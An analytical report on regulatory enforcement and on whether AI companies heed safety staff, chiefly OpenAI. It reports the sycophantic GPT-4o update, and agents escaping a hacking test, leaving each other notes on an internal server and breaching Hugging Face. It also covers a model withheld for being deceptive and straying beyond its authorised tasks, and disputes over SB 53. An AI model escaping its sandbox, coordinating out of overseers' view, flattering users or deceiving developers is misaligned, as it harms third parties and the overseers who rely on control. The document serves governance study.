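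After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, or about 1.7 fewer at each. Serious accidents also became less common. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement.

The improvement appeared only where unions were strong, so managers may have feared that their own workers would use another company's bad press to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Customers can react as well. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavourings manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after the press release about it. The school also reports that a former head of OSHA, who was not a neutral source, said companies' lawyers had told him their clients feared the press releases more than the fines.

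In Becker's model, publicity raises F without any change in the law, so it can partly make up for a low cap. But how much it raises F depends on who hears about the violation. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken the effect. Publicity might also do little to a company whose customers and workers don't care about the violation or have nowhere else to go.

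### Starting gently and escalating

Regulators have long argued about whether to punish companies or persuade them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed trying persuasion first and punishing companies that don't cooperate. They arranged the regulator's options in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, where most cases should end. The levels above it are warning letters, fines, criminal prosecution, suspending the company's licence and, at the top, revoking it. A regulator moves up a level when the company refuses to cooperate and back down when it starts to.

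If the battery maker skipped its test, for instance, the regulator would first explain the rule and ask for the test within a month. If the company ignored the request, the regulator would fine it, then stop its sales if it still refused. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that punishing every company immediately would antagonise those that meant to comply, while endless persuasion would let other companies exploit the regulator. The severe penalties should make persuasion more effective, even if the regulator rarely uses them.

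The evidence is mixed. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite reported in 1994 that Australian nursing homes complied better at their next inspection if the first inspectors had clearly disapproved of the violations but treated the managers with respect. Compliance fell where inspectors had treated managers as bad people. The study supports the idea that inspectors' style matters, but it didn't test escalation, and Braithwaite had helped develop the theory. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker looked for escalation more directly in 2009, among businesses that Australia's competition regulator had investigated, and found only limited support for the theory.

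American research on workplace safety suggests that inspections without penalties may not be enough to reduce injuries. Amelia Haviland and colleagues (2012) studied Pennsylvania manufacturers with between 20 and 250 employees. Injuries fell by roughly a fifth a year in the two years after inspections that ended in a penalty, while inspections without one had no clear effect. The penalties may not explain the whole difference, because inspectors penalise workplaces with more problems, which also have more room to improve.

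The pyramid also depends on the company believing that the regulator would use the sanctions at the top. The United States has only one maker of large airliners, so a threat to close Boeing for good isn't credible. In Boeing's criminal case, prosecutors escalated and then backed down. Long cooperation at the bottom of the pyramid can also lead to regulatory capture. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to give public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to take action themselves.

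### The conditions for success, and the problem of rare disasters

Most of the evidence that enforcement works comes from pollution and workplace injuries, which happen all the time and can be measured or counted. Only some of the conditions that made enforcement work there would also hold for a danger that might cause one disaster in decades.

| What helped | Evidence | Does it need frequent, measurable harm? |
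|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't choose or pay the checker | Gujarat auditors | No |
| Someone else repeats the measurement without warning | Gujarat; road tests of Volkswagen's cars | It needs something measurable, but no harm has to occur |
| The penalty is large enough and the regulator really imposes it | Gujarat's dirtiest factories | No, if the penalty is for breaking the rule and not only for causing harm |
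| Other companies hear about violations and fear the reaction | OSHA press releases | It needs a steady supply of violations and similar companies |
| Inspectors go where they can prevent most harm | OSHA's injury records | Yes |
| The regulator can respond to a company's past behaviour | Watch lists; the pyramid | It needs repeated encounters before anything terrible happens |

A regulator can check whether companies follow a safety rule even when the accidents it is meant to prevent are rare. For example, it could buy an electric bus battery, chill it overnight and run the required charging test itself instead of waiting for a fire. But this only shows whether the company follows the rule, and the rule may require the wrong test.

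Injuries are common enough that regulators can count them to find out whether inspections work. The California study covered about 5,600 company-years. If it had instead looked at a disaster that happens once in 1,000 company-years, the researchers would have expected five or six in the whole study. A 9% reduction would have prevented less than one, so they could not have told a good inspection programme from a useless one. A regulator of rare disasters has to rely much more on experts' judgement about which tests and near misses matter. Its success therefore also depends much more on whether anyone acts on those experts' warnings.

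## Have AI developers overruled their own safety staff?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has admitted that it once released an update even though some of its own testers had doubts. Most of the other reported cases rest on anonymous sources, or the company disputes them. Nobody has published anything like the Rogers Commission's hour-by-hour record for a decision at an AI company. Outsiders mostly depend on journalists, former employees and what the companies choose to report.

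### The testers who thought something felt off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please people. It flattered them, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

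Before the release, OpenAI had run automated tests and let a small number of users try the new version. The scores looked good and the users seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and chose to release it. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, the problem was obvious, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

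This was a mild override. Some of the testers were mainly uneasy about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the release process didn't include a test for it. The testers therefore had only an impression, while the test results were good. Boisjoly was in a similar position when he couldn't quantify his worry about cold O-rings. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials "overrule" the testers.

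OpenAI's rules for blocking a release seem to explain the decision better than production pressure does. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it, so it had no public launch date to meet. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress. Afterwards it promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

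OpenAI undid the update within days, but bad advice to someone in a crisis might do harm that restoring the old model can't undo. This weakens the argument OpenAI could make that the burden of proof belonged on the testers because an update is easy to reverse.

Seven weeks before the GPT-4o update, Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's team on readiness for advanced AI until 2024, complained that a company blog post seemed to demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted on a concern (Fortune, 2025). He was criticising the company's general attitude to advanced AI, so the GPT-4o decision doesn't prove him right, but it followed a similar pattern.

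### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test that should have kept them off the internet. (AI agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.) Since May, agents had been using an internal server as a message board to leave notes for one another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, published that August, staff noticed signs of trouble three times before it happened.

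| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Unclear |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious network activity to the cybersecurity test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server | Took the server offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
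| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, six days after the breach ended | Began stopping the test that day |

The agents got into Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July. Less than a week earlier, the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't realised that the message board existed or why it mattered.

These events show structural secrecy more clearly than an override. One team knew about the message board in May and the responders knew in June, but by early July the information hadn't reached the leaders who needed it. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention any expert who asked managers to stop the test and was refused. The warning on 27 June came from a monitoring tool, and on-call staff, not executives, decided to continue.

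Normalisation of deviance is possible but harder to establish. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so the responders may have taken the activity for ordinary test behaviour, much as NASA classified foam strikes as "in-family". But their reasons aren't public. NASA accepted worse and worse damage over many flights, whereas at OpenAI only about a month passed between the first sighting and the on-call decision, and the responders may not have known about the first sighting.

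The restart on 7 July is a closer parallel with NASA. Staff already knew that somebody else had taken control of the server. They resumed testing after fixing the weaknesses they knew about, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, a line that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also quoted. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face's site as early as 13 May. He said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major hack* that catching this at the time could have prevented the breach.

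All of these people already knew the outcome, and outsiders don't know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Even so, the on-call staff didn't have to foresee a breach to justify a pause. Stopping one test for a few days would probably have been a minor setback, so even a small chance of serious harm would have been reason enough.

OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of agent misbehaviour its staff must escalate, and to clarify who can decide to pause a test. That suggests the rules were unclear in June.

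### What two employees told executives

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, The New York Times, 29 September 2026) describes a case much closer to an override. Months before the breach, two employees e-mailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

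If this is accurate, the full warning reached the executives and they put the schedule first. The reporters had seen messages from the employees, which makes the account stronger than most anonymous complaints. But the full exchange isn't public, and we can't tell from a few quoted lines whether the executives understood the danger or thought it exaggerated. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took all security concerns seriously and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The article quotes no one denying that the exchange took place.

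*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) blamed greed and called for new management. The link between the e-mails and the breach is weaker than that suggests. The employees wanted better monitoring, which might have caught the agents sooner. But staff did notice the agents in May and June, and the test continued anyway, so more monitoring would have helped only if someone had also acted on what it showed.

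### Three dismissed researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Many AI models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before answering, which lets people check what the models are doing. The three worried that new designs would hide more of this reasoning. Balesni had written a proposal that AI companies avoid such designs. Korbak had also raised concerns that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wouldn't get enough access for its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

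The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies being the source, and the three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

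They give different accounts of what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak said the stated reason was that he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels. He told the public on X that talking to METR was his job, Associated Press (2026) reported.
- Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about the proposal, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. He and Korbak said that leaders cited their disappearing messages.
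- Wang said the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier. She said she had opened a sensitive e-mail by mistake and reported it immediately.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Its spokeswoman said that their use of Signal, which wasn't an approved channel, was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the e-mail was not itself the problem. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company also referred to a "pattern of misconduct".

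OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or what the pattern consisted of, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. The newsletter thezvi concedes that there may be legitimate legal and privacy reasons for this, but argues that the company's history justifies scepticism. It also quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Apparently, he hadn't lost his job for public criticism alone until then.

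The available evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI punished the three researchers for giving a warning or for breaching confidentiality. The two may be hard to separate, because the researchers' work involved discussing OpenAI's models with outsiders. The effect on colleagues could be bad either way. Korbak said some were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If employees can't tell what the three did wrong, they will probably avoid anything that looks similar, including frank conversations with auditors. In a letter to OpenAI's board, the researchers asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

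OpenAI's reasons for two earlier dismissals are also in dispute. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In February 2026, KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported that the company had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed plans for AI erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". These cases make a pattern of punishment more plausible, but they can't establish one while the facts are disputed.

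### Departures and reorganised teams

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly fired. One of the others, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up shares in the company so that he could criticise it.

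Apart from Leike's complaint about computing power, the departing staff rarely described a specific warning that managers had rejected. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested confidentiality agreements as one possible reason. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of advanced AI, but he could only guess why some of the others had resigned.

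Three anonymous sources told the Washington Post that year, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new test for catastrophic risks before the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. A spokesperson told the Post that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", but The Verge noted that another, anonymous company representative admitted squeezing the safety review into a single week and said this was "just not the best way to do it". This is good evidence of production pressure but not of an override, because nobody reported that the test had found a danger.

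OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times. It closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research department would find it harder to delay a product, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported.

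In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The newsletter Obsolete had earlier reported that a previous head of the team had quietly stepped down. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams taking over each risk. The dispute is therefore partly about whether that arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team.

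Moving safety staff doesn't overrule them, and it might help. The Next Web notes that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who work beside the engineers may see problems sooner. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board praised the Navy's submarine programme for keeping technical authority separate from delivery. Reports about OpenAI's reorganisation don't make clear whether Jain's staff could stop a release that the research department wanted.

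### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model. Frenkel and colleagues reported that the company was responding to concerns its own researchers had raised. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

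This is the clearest public case of an AI company heeding its safety staff when that was likely to be expensive. The company had no test for the problem that testers felt in GPT-4o, but for GPT-6.1 Astra it had both a test and a standard, which the model had failed. Two cases can't prove that this changed the outcome, but it would fit the earlier argument for setting thresholds before a warning arrives. Heeding the staff also matches OpenAI's 2025 promise that bad behaviour would block launches.

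OpenAI was also under far more scrutiny by then. State attorneys general were asking about the Hugging Face breach, and the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Nobody can tell whether it would have made the same choice under less scrutiny. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so holding back GPT-6.1 delayed the product line by weeks rather than ending it.

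Cases like this may well be more common than they appear, because when a company fixes or drops a product after an employee objects, neither the company nor the employee has much reason to publicise it.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Evidence from other developers is much thinner. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026. He said staff "constantly" faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic that September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* also reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Both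 men criticised the direction of the company or of the whole industry, and neither resignation, as reported, involved a specific objection that managers overruled.

In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release safely. It cited more than two dozen sources, some of whom wanted new training to stop. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* includes the companies' replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. It is too early to say whether the companies will heed the warning. They could keep the models unreleased and still ignore the employees who want new training to stop.

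Like OpenAI, Anthropic paused some of its tests in the summer after its models broke out of them. It was responding to an accident, so the pause doesn't show how the company treats warnings given beforehand.

According to Frenkel and colleagues, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, but not whether any of their staff had expected this. A New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026 was a chance to ask, as representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, complained that none of them could quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI didn't attend, despite a subpoena. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'* (2026) also quotes Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who warned about AI systems with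 the wrong goals but doesn't appear to have accused Google of overruling him. There seems to be no well-documented case of Google, Meta or SpaceXAI either overruling its safety staff or following their advice.

This list doesn't show that OpenAI is the worst of the developers, because a company that discloses less will look better in it. OpenAI has many outspoken former employees, attracts more reporters, and published a detailed report on its own failure. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that the agents' behaviour was partly "an OpenAI-specific problem", and blamed very bad security and sloppy training, but he thought the other companies weren't much better.

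### Are AI companies repeating what happened at NASA and Boeing?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies show the same four mechanisms that preceded the loss of Challenger and the 737 MAX crashes: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. Their paper doesn't cover the e-mails to OpenAI's executives or the October dismissals, so these cases are a partial test of its argument.

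The comparison holds best for structural secrecy. Barkett and colleagues' main evidence is the public departures of safety researchers, who may have left for many reasons. OpenAI's account of the message board is better evidence, because it gives the dates when different groups learned of the problem.

On production pressure, they claim that the burden of proof has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. But the four works they cite are general discussions of competition in AI, three of them from 2018 or earlier, and none could show how a company made a particular release decision in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is stronger support, because the company itself describes both the doubts and the good scores, and says which it chose to follow. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that production pressure doesn't always lead to a release.

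The alleged reply to the two employees would be strong evidence of production pressure, but it may not be an example of normalisation of deviance. Barkett and colleagues contrast Vaughan's sincere managers with the "amoral calculator", who knows something is unsafe but decides the benefits are worth it. An executive who answers a safety warning by citing the release date could be either type. The right remedy depends on which, because a larger expected penalty might deter a calculator but won't deter someone who sincerely sees no danger.

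Evidence for false assurance is weaker. Barkett and colleagues point out that when a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, the company may treat this as proof that both the model and the tests are good. That is plausible, and OpenAI did trust good scores when it released the sycophantic update. But those scores were misleading because the tests measured the wrong things, not because earlier releases had made anyone complacent. The paper also cites the Hugging Face breach, which proves that the danger was real but not that a run of safe tests had led staff to relax. No public document from an AI company contains an argument like Mulloy's appeal to the Titan rocket's record.

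AI companies have mostly written their own safety policies and run their own tests from the start, so "erosion" is the wrong word for what has happened to oversight. Barkett and colleagues themselves call the governance of AI "embryonic". The FAA, by contrast, had certified aircraft for decades before it handed so much of the work to Boeing. The lack of independent checks on AI companies is still a serious problem, but these checks need to be built for the first time, which may be harder than restoring them.

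Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge differences between AI companies and NASA or Boeing. Engineers could measure how far gas had burned into an O-ring, but with an AI model it is often unclear whether an odd result is a warning or normal behaviour. AI companies also employ large safety teams and talk openly about the risks, far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness of the risks is enough if the organisation stays the same, but admit that this is hard to verify.

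They also concede that "consistency is not proof", because safety researchers leave and companies rewrite their safety policies both when standards are slipping and when companies are learning under difficult conditions. They propose telling the two apart by tracking successive versions of those policies. The changes should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, whereas the rules should loosen after a competitor's move if companies are normalising danger. This is a sensible test, and much of the material is already public. But the test wouldn't show what happens to individual warnings, because a company can keep a strict policy and still overrule the person who invokes it.

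Barkett and colleagues also want researchers to collect testimony from former employees. That would help, but people who resign over safety are not a fair sample of those who raised concerns. A better record would cover every serious objection raised at a company over a year or two, including those that managers accepted, with the reply to each and what happened next. Without such a record, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's executives dismiss few safety warnings or most of them.

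Even the list of incidents is incomplete. Nolan (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 some OpenAI employees had known for weeks that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

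## Can AI developers sidestep the rules that bind them?

California and the European Union now have laws meant to make frontier developers report serious accidents and keep their safety promises. No court or regulator appears to have found that a developer broke either law. OpenAI admits that its agents broke into other organisations' computers, but it is much less clear that this violated a rule written for AI.

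### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and must:

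- write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from using its models internally
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and their results
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
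- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks or about whether it follows its framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but aren't subject to this penalty.

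California's governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and an analysis for the state Assembly called SB 53 a "light-touch approach". Legislators then dropped the bill's requirement for outside audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a later Assembly analysis.

SB 53's computing threshold may already exclude many important models. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. On a plain reading of the law, those are not frontier models, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish reports on them, however capable they are. Better training methods could keep models below the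 threshold without anyone trying to avoid the law. From January 2027 a state agency must recommend updates to the definition every year, but the legislature would still have to adopt them. The EU's corresponding threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of these models.

### A standard the company can rewrite

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a safety framework must address but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer can also change its framework at any time without approval, even to weaken it. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

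There are decent reasons for this design. Developers know their models best, and a detailed rule written in 2025 might have been obsolete within a year. A published plan also gives outsiders something to hold the company to. But the design gives developers a reason to be vague. If the battery maker could write its own rule, promising "appropriate cold-weather testing" would be legally safer than promising a test at −15 °C, because nobody could easily prove that it had broken the vaguer promise.

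OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is fairly specific by comparison. It sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An internal group of experts, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice without breaking the framework, though a board committee oversees them. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

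In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the company names this one as its framework under SB 53. The new framework's top tier for cyberattacks repeats the older document's definition of Critical almost word for word. Under the older document, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. In the newer document's sections on risk tiers and mitigations, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not promise to halt development.

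If a court treated only the newer document as binding, OpenAI's promise to stop development might have no force under SB 53. This loophole is plausible, but there is no evidence that OpenAI created it deliberately. The company says that the two documents together describe its practices, and it wrote the newer one partly to satisfy European law. It also said openly that it would keep updating the newer document. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many developers are quietly walking back their safety commitments.

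The promise to halt development became important within two months. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several safety experts thought the models involved in the Hugging Face breach had reached the Critical level. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the breach but conceded that the phrase about severity left room for argument.

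In August OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had slowed down, including a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, while it strengthened its research environments. Its promise to halt lasts only until it has "specified" what adequate safeguards would be, and OpenAI decides when it has done that. Even a short halt could therefore satisfy the promise, and an outsider would find it very hard to show that the company had broken it.

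### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law.

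The argument is about one row of a table in the *Preparedness Framework*. For a High cybersecurity model, OpenAI must, among other things, "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model working against its developers, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging research. The danger, according to the adjacent column, is that a model able to escape OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

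The Midas Project read the row as requiring the safeguards for any High cybersecurity model in wide use inside the company. OpenAI said the safeguards were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it later. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

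The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The phrase about autonomy is in the explanation of the risk, not in the list of requirements, and OpenAI included other conditions in the requirements where it wanted them. An earlier LessWrong forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, read the row the same way, though it added "probably". OpenAI's reading still makes some sense. If the safeguards address a danger that arises only in autonomous models, a model without autonomy doesn't need them. A second table in the framework also mentions a report on misalignment safeguards specifically in its entry on long-range autonomy.

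Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to know whether the model was autonomous. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test of autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson said the Safety Advisory Group and other internal experts had confirmed the result.

Other evidence in the safety report is mixed. Testers from a US government institute saw the model make useful progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours. OpenAI's testers thought the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

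OpenAI assigned the burden of proof differently for the two abilities. It had no definite evidence that the model's hacking skills were High, but treated them as High because it couldn't rule this out. It couldn't rule out long-range autonomy with much confidence either, yet it went ahead without the extra safeguards.

The framework offered a more cautious route, since it lets OpenAI argue "lack of autonomous capability" in a formal safeguards report, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have had to make that argument in such a report rather than rely on its monitoring of internal use. That monitoring checked the model's work only afterwards, and OpenAI conceded that it would not have been adequate for a safeguards report.

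This is an ordinary dispute over meaning, and nobody with authority has settled it. California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating. Good faith might protect OpenAI from a charge of making misleading statements, but SB 53 has no similar excuse for failing to follow a framework. In July Johnston argued that the models in the Hugging Face breach plainly had long-range autonomy, since they had reportedly worked on their own for days, and asked where the safeguards were now. That is a fair question about the later models, but the breach doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

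### Missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project made a second set of accusations, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes risk tiers from one to three for threats such as cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September.

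OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under the *Preparedness Framework*, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had published the results.

The omission probably matters little for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had publicly rated Astra as Critical, and anyone who compares the two documents can see that this is the same as tier three. It matters more for loss of control, because the *Preparedness Framework* has no such category, so readers couldn't work out the tier from another rating. OpenAI's escaped agents had also just illustrated the danger of losing control.

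This accusation rests on SB 53 itself, not on an ambiguous phrase in a table. The law requires a summary of the risk assessments made under the framework, with their results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control, it should have published a summary. If it didn't, it may have failed to follow its framework. But OpenAI's wording gives it some protection. It promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". A court would have to decide whether those words excuse leaving out a whole category for three releases in a row. The case against OpenAI looks stronger here than in February, but it remains an allegation.

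### Which accidents does anyone have to report?

Many people would assume that a law on catastrophic AI risks covers AI agents that escape from a test and break into another company. Under SB 53, a developer has to report only four kinds of incident:

| Reportable incident | Does the Hugging Face breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No |
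| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Probably not, because the damage was far below the law's thresholds |
| A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

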